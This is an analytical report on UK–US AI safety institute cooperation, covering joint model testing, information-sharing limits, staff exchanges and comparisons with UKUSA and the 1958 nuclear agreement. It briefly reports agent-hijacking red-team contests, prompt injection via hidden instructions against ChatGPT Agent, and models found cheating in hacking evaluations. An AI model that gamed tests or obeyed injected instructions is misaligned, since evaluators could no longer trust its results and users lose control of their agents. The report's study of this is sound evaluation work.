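The UK government's summary does not define "publicly accessible model". In the narrow sense, the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), so anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. In the broad sense, outsiders can use the model through a website or a paid service, but it stays on machines they do not control. Claude 3, for example, was accessible only in the broad sense.

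Testers who download a model have a copy that never changes, so another team can repeat the test a year later on the same model. The developer can't see their questions or cut them off. With a paid service, the developer can close the account, update the model halfway through a test, or add a filter between the model and the user that makes it hard to know where a refusal came from. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, warn that researchers who probe companies' models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

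The British institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), faced a milder version of this problem with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot opened the model to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes released their joint results on 23 July, before the weights were out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the model's hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of their hacking tests, so they based their estimate of its overall ability on a single set of 41 tasks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, which lets others run the model on their own machines.

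Either kind of public model was an easy first step for joint testing. Testers need no special permission beyond accepting a licence or terms of service. The two teams can swap raw transcripts and publish their scores without exposing a company's secrets, and an outsider with the same model can check the work. A downloadable model is also fairly safe from political interference, since a request like the one The Straits Times reported the Trump administration made to American developers would have little effect on it.

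The test questions may need to stay secret even when the model is public. Publishing questions about making pathogens could help people who want to cause harm, and developers might train later models on them, which would make the test unreliable. A joint test is therefore easiest to publish when it uses public questions on harmless subjects, and the institutes began with a test of this kind.

### The steps of a joint test

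Two teams that want comparable results have to do roughly the following.

1. Choose a model and record the exact version. Developers often release several sizes under one name, and some testers run a compressed copy to save memory, which can change the answers.
2. Agree on the tasks, and on whether both teams run the same ones or draw separate samples from a common bank.
3. Fix the prompts, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the maximum length of an answer.
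4. Run the tests separately, each team with its own staff and machines.
5. Score the answers by the same rules. This is easy for a sum and much harder for a half-finished hacking attempt.
6. Compare the scores, with a margin of error for each.
7. Explain any gap that is too big for chance, usually by reading transcripts side by side.

The "shared approach to model evaluations" matters most when the teams set the prompts and score the responses. Without it, they can't tell whether a difference in their results comes from the model or from their own choices.

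Running everything twice lets each team catch the other's mistakes. Otherwise, a bug in one team's code would go straight into the joint result.

### An invented example

Suppose the two institutes test the same model, each on 200 tasks drawn at random from one large bank. In this hypothetical example, the model solves 62% of the British team's tasks and 55% of the American team's. Is the seven-point difference meaningful?

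A score's variance is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. The teams drew their tasks separately, so the variances add, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.55 × 0.45/200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points. The 7-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors. Two teams using identical methods would see a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. The gap may well be due to chance, so neither team has grounds to accuse the other of a mistake.

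If each team ran 800 tasks, the standard error would halve to about 2.5 points, and the same gap would be nearly three standard errors. The teams could get a similar improvement without adding tasks if both ran the same 200, because then neither could draw an easier set. If the model solved 20 tasks only for the British and 6 only for the Americans, the scores would again be 62% and 55%, and the standard error would also be about 2.5 points.

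Now suppose that both teams run the same 200 tasks but write different prompts. The American prompt asks for an answer straight away, while the British one asks the model to work through the problem first. The model solves 78 of the 120 single-step tasks with either prompt. Of the 80 multi-step tasks, it solves 46 with the British prompt and 32 with the American one. The British total is 124 and the American total is 110, so the scores are again 62% and 55%.

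In this case the difference between the scores is real, and a larger sample would only make it clearer. Both teams have measured correctly. The British score is closer to what a user skilled at prompting could get from the model, and the American score is closer to what a casual user would get. The teams could not choose one score to give a minister unless they had decided beforehand what they were trying to measure.

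### The test of Llama 3.1

Staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint exercise in October and November 2024. They did so for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of nine countries and the EU, shortly before its first meeting, in San Francisco. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise.

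The teams picked three public benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers). GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage can't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. MMMLU tests knowledge in fourteen languages. None of these covers the bioterrorism and nuclear war that Raimondo had talked about at the signing. The teams also accepted that models probably already scored too close to the top on GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 for the results to reveal much, but they wanted to learn how to run a test together and said that they were not looking for new findings about safety.

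Their specialists met weekly and wrote down every setting. They also ran the model on two testing platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (which has nothing to do with the company behind Kimi), to see how well the tools worked alongside each other. All three institutes ran the first two benchmarks, with these results:

| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | How the team prompted on SQuAD2.0 |
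|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before debugging) | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

(F1 combines how many of the model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds.)

On the maths problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams swapped code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that their software differed in how it picked the final answer out of the model's text and in how long a response it allowed. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to within 0.2 points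 of the American one.

The reading test produced a larger gap, which debugging couldn't remove because the teams had deliberately written different prompts to see the effect. The American team, which had spent extra time tuning its prompt, scored 9.4 points above the British team. The margins of error were 0.3 and 0.4 points, so the gap can't be chance. But the prompts differed in several ways at once, so the results don't show which difference mattered most. The teams therefore reported a range of scores across prompting styles instead of settling on one.

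Only the American team ran the language benchmark, so there were no other results to compare. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. Part of the gap may have arisen because the team wrote all the worked reasoning examples in English. Network members suggested involving native speakers next time.

The exercise met the commitment as published, even with Singapore also involved, because both institutes separately tested the same downloadable model and compared their results. Someone who expected a safety test could reasonably be disappointed, but the summary did not specify what the test should cover.

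Neither government seems to have presented the exercise as fulfilling the memorandum's promise. The U.S. Department of Commerce's fact sheet on the San Francisco meeting called it the network's "first-ever" joint test and a pilot for larger ones before the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but did not connect it with the memorandum. Perhaps the Americans, who chaired the network, preferred to present the test as the network's achievement. The promise may also have started to look modest. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* shows that on 19 November 2024, the day before the meeting opened, the two institutes published a joint test of a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet they had tested before its release, and that one of OpenAI's o1 followed in December.

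### Public models after Llama

The network ran two more exercises, with less and less American involvement. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, February 2025) reports tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the tests, and the US only advised on the hacking results. Having learned from the Llama exercise, the teams agreed on all the prompts for the hacking tests at the start, which they said saved time when they reviewed the results.

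The US did not take part in the July 2025 exercise, which tested AI agents and is described in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Of the three exercises, it had the best design for explaining gaps between teams' results. For the hacking tests, teams from the UK, the EU and Australia started from the same settings, including ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. They then varied settings such as the number of attempts or the model's prompt to see what changed.

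The exercise also found faults in the testing that would have hurt any team working alone. The models had run into bugs in the test environment on between 13% and 40% of the hacking tasks they failed. In the tests for fraud and leaked information, the models used as automatic judges disagreed with human reviewers about a quarter of the time. However, the summary identifies the tested models only by letter, so outside readers can't repeat the work, which removes much of the advantage of testing public models.

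None of the published accounts gives a reason for the American withdrawal. Adan and colleagues coded each institute's role in all three exercises and had found no later exercise by October 2026.

The two institutes kept working together outside the network's exercises. In April 2025 the US institute became a co-judge of a public contest, set up by the UK institute and hosted by the company Gray Swan, in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave (Gray Swan, 2025). Both institutes also helped analyse another Gray Swan contest, in which people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, contestants found at least one attack that worked on every model. These projects are looser than a joint test, since the contestants did the attacking and several AI companies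 took part in the analysis.

At other times the institutes tested the same public model separately. In July 2026 both published results for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged its hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the best closed models. Their agreement is reassuring, arguably more so than a joint result, because neither team had adjusted its methods to fit the other's.

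Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI tested whether Kimi K3 could write working attacks on known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. This was the first joint test of a public model to deal directly with a danger the ministers might have recognised. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so on about half the tasks.

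An eight-point lead on 41 tasks would be weak evidence on its own that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2, but a separate test supports the same conclusion. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

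This test differed from the Llama exercise in two ways. The write-up gives a single set of scores for both institutes, so outsiders can't see who ran what or whether the teams' results ever differed. The institutes also tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. The developers presumably cooperated, so even this test of a public model depended partly on private access, which the institutes needed for the comparison.

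The most lasting result of this work may be written guidance on methods. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), finished its first such document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers settings, scoring rules, logs, debugging and how much effort to put into getting a model's best performance. These are roughly the things that went wrong or differed in the Llama exercise.

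The Americans contributed to this work even though they had stopped joining the network's tests. NIST wrote that CAISI had hosted members in San Diego in December 2025 to look for common practices, and that the consensus reflected many of its own efforts. The guidance is voluntary, but it is the closest public equivalent of the "shared approach" that the memorandum promised.

### Does a public test show anything about unreleased models?

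The best argument for jointly testing a public model is that it is practice for testing models before release. Singapore's first maths score was wrong by more than six points, and the teams found the error only because they could share everything. In a test before release, a contract might stop them from exchanging transcripts, and the developer might be days from launching, so it is far better to find such errors on Llama. The software, scoring rules and working relationship carry over to a confidential test, even if the scores don't.

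Public models trail closed ones by a fairly short time, which the British institute estimated at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Results on today's strongest closed models are therefore a decent forecast of what anyone will be able to download within a year. But the short gap doesn't show that tests of a public model such as Llama or Kimi K3 can be used to judge a model nobody outside the company has seen.

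The evidence that results from public models carry over to newer ones is discouraging. The UK AISI researchers cautioned that their estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In December 2026, CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had carried out original security research on their own, which testers had not seen before. In the hijacking contest, attacks that beat the sturdier models usually worked on the weaker ones too, but not the reverse, so attacks that work on a poorly defended public model may show very little about a better-defended new one.

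Testing methods also become outdated, which weakens the rehearsal argument but does not defeat it. In the July 2025 exercise, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, so a team could reasonably have kept the lower limit. The participants warned that this might not hold for stronger models. By 2026 the British institute had found that raising such limits did change how capable a model appeared, and Kimi K3 was allowed 100 million tokens for the network attack it completed, forty times the 2.5 million limit. A team that had kept its 2025 setting would probably have underestimated a 2026 model. The institute also reported in July 2026 finding models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, a problem that testing Llama on school maths could not have prepared anyone for.

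A public test is therefore good evidence of the testers' abilities, but only with models about as capable as those they practised on. This is a reason to repeat the exercise whenever models change much. The memorandum called for "at least one" exercise and did not call for repeating it as models changed.

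## Sharing information, research and staff

The institutes could publish their results on Llama 3.1 because anyone could download the model. Most of what testers learn about frontier models is more sensitive. According to the UK government's summary, the institutes intend to share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts", which can limit what UK testers tell their US colleagues.

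### Contracts, secrets and classification

Contracts are probably the limit that testers meet most often. A developer that lends an institute an unreleased model may also hand over material that a competitor or an attacker would want. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave the British institute for tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, including unreleased versions of those safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This material would make the safeguards easier to break, so the company has good reason to control who sees it.

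It is less clear which of these arrangements are legally binding contracts. The UK government's memorandum with OpenAI, which raises the possibility of a new information-sharing programme, is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". The last phrase allows for separate, binding confidentiality agreements. Even without one, an institute that shared results against a company's wishes would risk losing access to the company's next model.

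Trade secret law applies whatever the contract says. In the US, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority faces up to a year in prison and removal from office. In England, a company can sue for breach of confidence.

Freedom of information law can force an agency to release what it holds. Once a British finding is in NIST's files, almost anyone can ask for it, including the developer's rivals. The American law exempts trade secrets, confidential commercial information and classified material. The British law has exemptions for information given to the government in confidence, commercial interests and confidential information from another state.

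The confidence exemption in British freedom of information law covers a company's own documents well, but it is a poor fit for the institute's test results because the institute produced them itself. To withhold those results, officials would probably have to rely on the commercial exemption and weigh the public interest in disclosure. These rules don't prevent sharing, but they give a cautious lawyer a reason to send the Americans a summary instead of the transcripts.

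Classification is the third limit. Governments restrict secret information to people with a security clearance and a need to see it. A test of a commercial chatbot can produce such information if its questions draw on secret knowledge of weapons. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in 2023 that only governments could run national security evaluations, because these need "access to very sensitive knowledge". Britain and America have exchanged secrets since the Second World War, most closely between GCHQ and the NSA, so classification need not stop the institutes from sharing results. But both institutes would need cleared staff and secure systems, and the one receiving the material would normally need permission to pass it on.

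The UK's renewed partnership with Canada, which the Cabinet Office announced in October 2026, provides for sending sensitive reporting through "appropriate Five Eyes channels". The Five Eyes are the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence. The published summary of the US memorandum does not name a channel.

Laws and regulations can also change suddenly. On Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order from the Trump administration to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company took both offline to comply and complained that the order did not specify the national security concerns. IANS's *Anthropic pauses foreign access to advanced AI models over US directive* (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside and outside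 the United States, including Anthropic employees.

The Commerce Department, which includes the US institute, lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. During the eighteen days they were in force, Anthropic could not lawfully have let a British tester use either model without an exception.

### A hypothetical case

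Suppose a British tester is examining an American company's unreleased model. The model finds an unknown flaw in widely used office software and writes a program that exploits it. The tester thinks the US institute should know.

The tester's manager would first ask a colleague to repeat the run, which needs no permission, because faults in the test environment are common. The institute would then tell the company and could ask at the same time whether it may tell the Americans. If the company's agreement with the institute already allows that, asking is a courtesy. If not, someone with authority at the company has to consent, perhaps a few days before a launch. The company might agree, since it would probably prefer both governments to hear the same careful account. It might also refuse, for fear that the US government would delay the release.

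Meanwhile, British security officials would decide how sensitive the write-up is. They might treat the flaw and the model separately. Because the flaw is in somebody else's software, British cyber officials could probably report it to the software's maker and their American counterparts without mentioning AI. They would have to wait for the company before disclosing that a commercial model found it.

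How many people must agree depends on the detail. A plausible division looks like this.

| What the US institute would receive | Who would probably have to agree |
|---|---|
| A hint to ask the company about its hacking tests | A senior manager at the UK institute, and the company if the testing itself is confidential |
| The finding in general terms, with scores | The company |
| Prompts and full transcripts | The company, and security officials, because the transcripts contain the attack |
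| The working attack program | Security officials, and perhaps the maker of the flawed software |
| The model | The company, which would have to provide it directly |

The company might also set conditions on what the US institute does with a report after receiving it. A company that lets a few NIST specialists read a report has not agreed to share it with the whole federal government, and the institute runs a group of experts from several agencies who give feedback on its tests.

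If the company refused outright, the British institute could press it to tell the Americans itself, or ministers could override the refusal. English courts recognise a public interest defence to breach of confidence, and a serious danger to the public is one of the strongest grounds for it. The government could probably override a company this way only once, because other developers would then hesitate to give it access to their models. The memorandum would do little to support the government's case, because by its own terms it is non-binding and subject to contracts.

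### The August 2024 company agreements

In June 2024, within three months of the signing, Anthropic announced that it had given the UK institute its new model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to test before release, and that the institute had shared its results with the US institute under the memorandum. The US institute had no agreement with any developer at that point. Anthropic presumably approved of the sharing, since it publicised the arrangement itself. It did not say how much detail the US institute received.

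On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced its own memoranda of understanding, one with Anthropic and one with OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they gave the institute early access to new models and provided for joint work on ways to measure and reduce risks. NIST added that the institute planned to give both companies feedback on safety improvements, "in close collaboration with its partners at the U.K. AI Safety Institute".

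That last sentence is why people understand the agreements to provide for work with the British. But NIST presented this work as the institute's plan, not as a term that the companies had signed, and neither agreement seems to be public in full. The companies had probably consented, since they would hardly have let NIST announce a plan that their agreements ruled out. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described both agreements as not legally binding. If so, the institutes were relying on the companies' continued goodwill.

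The testing of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet supports the inference. Staff from both institutes tested the model during a limited period of early access, and NIST wrote that they shared their findings with Anthropic before the release. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, less than eight weeks after the announcement.

The governments could not have arranged this alone, because the companies controlled access. A developer that has an agreement with each institute can give both of them the model and its documents, and can allow them to talk to each other. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) refers to the company's "respective agreements" with the two institutes, which is consistent with this arrangement.

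Direct access also lets the institutes work in parallel without exchanging much, as they did for OpenAI in 2025. The American team looked for ways to hijack ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and found two security flaws. The flaws, combined with a trick that feeds the AI hidden instructions, let the team take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British team worked on the biological safeguards and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI's account does not indicate that either team saw the other's findings.

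NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) described the evaluations as "completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute". That could mean that the two teams exchanged transcripts daily, or only that they tested the same company's products in the same summer. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* praises the collaboration but gives no more detail about it.

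The American agreements have since changed. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and added that the earlier ones had been renegotiated to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives. MeriTalk identified the earlier ones as those with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations. The new agreements support testing in classified environments, which could make the results harder to share abroad. NIST's announcement does not mention the UK. A press release is weak evidence of a contract's terms, but any permission the companies gave in 2024 may have changed.

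The strongest limit on sharing in 2026 was a White House request that developers keep new models from British testers until US officials had checked them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Politico's reporting, which Stan (2026) relayed in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An official explained the request by saying "Because they're American companies". Anthropic did not give the UK institute its Mythos 5.1 model.

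In October, after the Americans had relented, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed to be "very confident" of testing the latest models. But *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Narayan also told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the American reversal, while Narayan credited a recent summit with bringing ministers and technology bosses together.

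### Research in common

The research clause includes the phrase "sociotechnical policy alignment". Suppose both institutes find that a model can guide a beginner through most of a dangerous laboratory procedure. The resulting risk depends on how many beginners would try, whether suppliers check their orders and how quickly the police would notice. Sociotechnical research would study these factors alongside the model, and policy alignment would mean that the two governments drew similar conclusions, for example about which test result should lead to a warning.

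Both sides already used the term "sociotechnical". In its founding paper for the institute, the British department promised "sociotechnical infrastructure" for understanding and governing advanced AI, and NIST's voluntary risk framework treats AI systems as inherently socio-technical. However, the two institutes appear to have published little or nothing together that fits the term, and their joint work is nearly all about measurement.

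| Date | Output | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Inspect, open-source software for running evaluations | UK institute |
| November 2024 | Report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Both |
| November 2024 | Report on the Llama 3.1 exercise | Both, with Singapore |
| December 2024 | Report on OpenAI's o1 | Both |
| January 2025 | A version of AgentDojo, a public test of hijacking attacks, that runs in Inspect | US institute |
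| June 2026 | Engineering Playbook, further software behind the British evaluations | UK institute |
| July 2026 | Assessment of Kimi K3 | Both |
| July 2026 | Guidance on automated evaluation | The international network, including both |

Inspect may be the most useful item here, although the UK built it alone. UK AISI released it as open source less than six weeks after the signing, so American staff could use it without a contract or clearance. They did so when they adapted AgentDojo, a test written by researchers outside government, to run on Inspect. This kind of reuse is close to what "interoperable" ought to mean. UK AISI extended the same approach in its June 2026 playbook by publishing parts of its own research software.

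The institutes seem to have published no joint evaluation of a single named model between their reports on o1 and Kimi K3. They were still cooperating, and both helped analyse Gray Swan's hijacking contest. But most of the published detail on the 2025 safeguards work came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both institutes pointed readers to the companies' posts instead of writing up the tests themselves. This is a drawback for outsiders, because a company chooses which of its own weaknesses to describe.

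The joint publications study how models behave, not how to make them safer. The "AI safety technical research" promised in the summary would include methods for training models to behave better, so the research clause has been only partly fulfilled. This is understandable, since both institutes were set up to test models and the companies gave them access for that purpose.

### Lending people

In a secondment, an employee works for a host organisation for a fixed period, typically several months, while keeping their job with their original employer. The original employer normally continues to pay their salary.

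A British tester whose manager agreed to a loan to the US institute would still need a visa, probably the J visa for exchange visitors. McKenzie and Taylor (2026), in *FYI science policy news*, reported that from 15 September 2026 the US would limit stays on that visa to four years, which is long enough for a six-month loan. Security clearance is harder to arrange because the US generally gives it only to its own citizens. The British government would have to vouch for its tester's clearance, and the US would have to accept it.

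Company secrets are harder still to share with a visiting tester. American trade secret law binds federal employees, and a visiting foreigner may not count as one, so the tester would probably have to sign a separate confidentiality agreement. Developers might also have to consent. It is also unclear what the tester could say after going home about documents that a company had given only to the Americans.

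Physics Today (2026) counted about 2,800 employees and 3,200 visiting associates at NIST. It also reported in February 2026 that foreign researchers were looking for new posts after hearing that NIST would limit noncitizens to three years, counting time already served. In March the acting director, Craig Burkhardt, told staff in an email that there was no such limit, according to Boulder Reporting Lab. Three years would be long enough for a secondment, so the bigger problem was probably the uncertainty, which would make British managers reluctant to send staff.

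The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models would have caused more trouble. A British secondee at the US institute would still have been a foreign national, so while the order lasted they presumably could not have used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the models the institute most needed to understand.

The institutes intended only to "explore" exchanges, so neither side was obliged to do more than consider them. The official accounts of their joint work from 2024 to 2026 do not mention a secondee in either direction. One or two people could have moved without an announcement, but ministers had promoted exchanges at the signing and would probably have publicised a success. The two governments included talent exchanges again in their 2025 technology deal, which suggests that they did not consider the matter finished.

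Some expertise moved between the two countries through ordinary hiring, which needed no agreement between governments. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, sat on the advisory board of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce before becoming the US institute's head of AI safety in April 2024.

On 20 May 2024 Donelan announced that the British institute would also base some of its own staff in the United States, at an office opening in San Francisco that summer. Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco* reported that a research director would lead the first technical team there. UK AISI's *Announcing our San Francisco office* gives three reasons for the office: hiring, close work with the US institute and contact with other AI researchers.

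Of these, hiring looks like the strongest. San Francisco is home to OpenAI and Anthropic and to many people qualified to test their models, some of whom would not move to London on a civil service salary. It is a less obvious choice for working with the US institute, since NIST's headquarters are in Maryland, but the three-hour time difference is easier than the eight hours between San Francisco and London.

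An office also avoids the worst complications of a secondment. Its staff work for the British government throughout, so they do not have divided loyalties or need to work out which country's secrets they may take home. But they learn less, because they do not work in the American team or see its files. Having an office also did not exempt British staff from American restrictions. The June order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so a British tester near Anthropic's offices had no more right to use the models than one in London.

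## How it compares with earlier US–UK agreements

Britain and America had been exchanging secrets for more than eighty years when Raimondo and Donelan signed the memorandum, and some press coverage compared it with the closest of those arrangements, the partnership between GCHQ and the NSA. SiliconANGLE's *US and UK governments agree deal to collaborate on AI safety testing* (2024) reports that Donelan told the Financial Times the memorandum was modelled on that partnership. The Financial Times's own report made the comparison without attributing it to anyone, and Computing's *UK and USA sign joint agreement on AI safety* repeated it as fact.

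Donelan is the most likely source of the comparison, since the paper had interviewed her, but she may have meant it loosely. The published summary and the two press releases mention neither agency, and no American official seems to have made the comparison in public. "Modelled on" could mean that the drafters borrowed rules from the intelligence agreement, or only that ministers hoped the institutes would become as close as the two agencies. Outsiders can roughly check the first meaning because the agencies have released their founding texts.

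### How GCHQ and the NSA share

Signals intelligence means intercepting other people's communications and breaking any codes they use. NSA's *The International Agreements* (2021) traces the partnership to a meeting in London on 31 August 1940, where the American brigadier general George Strong suggested that the two countries exchange intelligence, including their progress against foreign ciphers. The war in Europe had begun a year earlier, so Computing's claim that the partnership pre-dates the Second World War, which GCHQ and NSA (2021) also made in an anniversary statement, is right only if the war is dated from America's entry in 1941.

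Early in 1941, four junior American officers sailed to Britain with a machine for reading Japan's diplomatic cipher. Their hosts at Bletchley Park, where Sunak held the AI summit in 2023, let them go anywhere, talk to anyone and take notes. The two countries had a general understanding that they would share intelligence, but the detailed written rules came later.

In June 1943, the War Department and the British codebreakers agreed to exchange everything they learned about the signals and ciphers of the Axis armies and air forces (War Department, 1943). The Americans took main responsibility for Japanese military traffic and the British for German and Italian. Liaison officers from each side could see all the decoded messages. An American team would also go to Britain, work on German machine ciphers with British equipment and learn to solve them independently. The War Department told its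 chiefs that this experience would help the United States become independent in the field. The Americans were relying on a British team with a head start, much as Donelan described the two institutes in 2024.

A British colonel and an American general signed the peacetime agreement, first called BRUSA and now known as UKUSA, in March 1946. The draft that negotiators had approved the previous November, NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), has twelve short paragraphs. Its central rule, which the signed version kept, makes the exchange of results "unrestricted on all work undertaken except when specifically excluded".

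The draft set different rules for withholding results and methods. A side needed the other's agreement to withhold any of its results, such as decoded messages. It could withhold a method or technique without agreement if its "special interests" required this, but it had to notify the other side and describe what it was withholding well enough to convey its significance. Each side intended to keep both kinds of exception to a minimum.

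The appendices, reproduced in NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946), add nearly thirty pages of working detail. Each side was to give the other its finished intelligence "without request and as a matter of routine", and copies of raw intercepted messages on the same terms. Each side also had to send regular reports on every cipher it was studying, including roughly how many people were working on it. They adopted a common system for naming foreign ciphers and agreed to standardise translations of doubtful words and keep eliminating duplicated work.

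Under some of the appendices, the US Navy would lend radio and terminal equipment for a transatlantic teletype link, and the Admiralty would supply the aerials, electricity and a building at the British end. When the files opened in 2010, Edward Hampshire of the UK National Archives called them "the nuts and bolts of how it works", in a BBC report that History News Network ran as *Details of secret US-UK 'spying pact' released*. The agencies kept drafting and revising the appendices for ten years after the signing, according to NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*.

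The 1946 rules on staff were firmer than the memorandum's. Each side had to keep a senior liaison official in the other's country. Liaison officials normally had unrestricted access to the parts of the other's agencies that produced signals intelligence, except the sections that kept general background files. But any further staff, including working groups inside the other's agencies, had to be agreed case by case. NSA (1953) was still recording informal talks about basing an American screening group at GCHQ in peacetime. The liaison system has lasted, and Engelsberg Ideas' *Five Eyes* notes that GCHQ has an office on the NSA's executive floor.

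The agreement also forbade either side to reveal its existence. GCHQ and the NSA released the founding documents only in June 2010, after freedom-of-information requests in both countries. The NSA's announcement, *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), described the 1946 agreement as still the foundation of the agencies' cooperation. The released papers ended in 1956. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) described a lawsuit that had obtained some appendices from the next five years, but the campaign group had still not seen the current text. Any comparison of the AI memorandum with UKUSA therefore relies on rules more than sixty years old, which the agencies may have changed.

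Officials also did not always follow the rules. According to the NSA, some recent historians have claimed that during the war, naval officers on each side thought the other was withholding promised material and considered breaking off relations. The NSA attributes the partnership's survival to leaders who found it useful and to codebreakers who got on well. Written rules did not prevent the quarrels, but they gave the aggrieved side a standard to cite in its complaints. The published summary of the AI memorandum contains no comparable standard for sharing information.

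### The nuclear agreement of 1958

Congress, by contrast, stopped nuclear cooperation for more than a decade. British scientists had worked on the wartime atomic bomb, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred the United States from sharing weapons information even with Britain. In mid-1958 Congress relaxed the law to let the government share sensitive weapons information, but only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own weapons. Britain, which had tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, was the only ally that then met the condition.

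The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, and it binds them in international law. It lists the purposes for which they exchange classified information:

- making defence plans;
- training people to use nuclear weapons and to defend against them;
- assessing the nuclear capabilities of potential enemies;
- designing delivery systems, such as missiles, that suit the warheads they carry;
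- research on military reactors.

The governments jointly decide what information is necessary for these purposes. A separate clause covers other information about the weapons, which a government provides when it decides the recipient needs it to improve its own weapons. In 1959 the two countries added terms for transferring nuclear materials and non-nuclear weapon parts.

The agreement covers highly sensitive information but does not make sharing automatic. Someone must first judge that a particular exchange is necessary, and the agreement and the law behind it then provide a secure way to make it. Joint working groups of scientists from Britain's weapons establishment at Aldermaston and the American weapons laboratories do much of the technical work on particular subjects. The agreement's text is public, but most of the groups' work is secret.

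The terms on materials and equipment used to have an expiry date, which the governments extended about every ten years, most recently in 2014. In 2024, the year of the AI memorandum, they removed the date. That amendment went to Congress and Parliament, so legislators could read it, but they had no such chance with the AI memorandum.

### The science agreements

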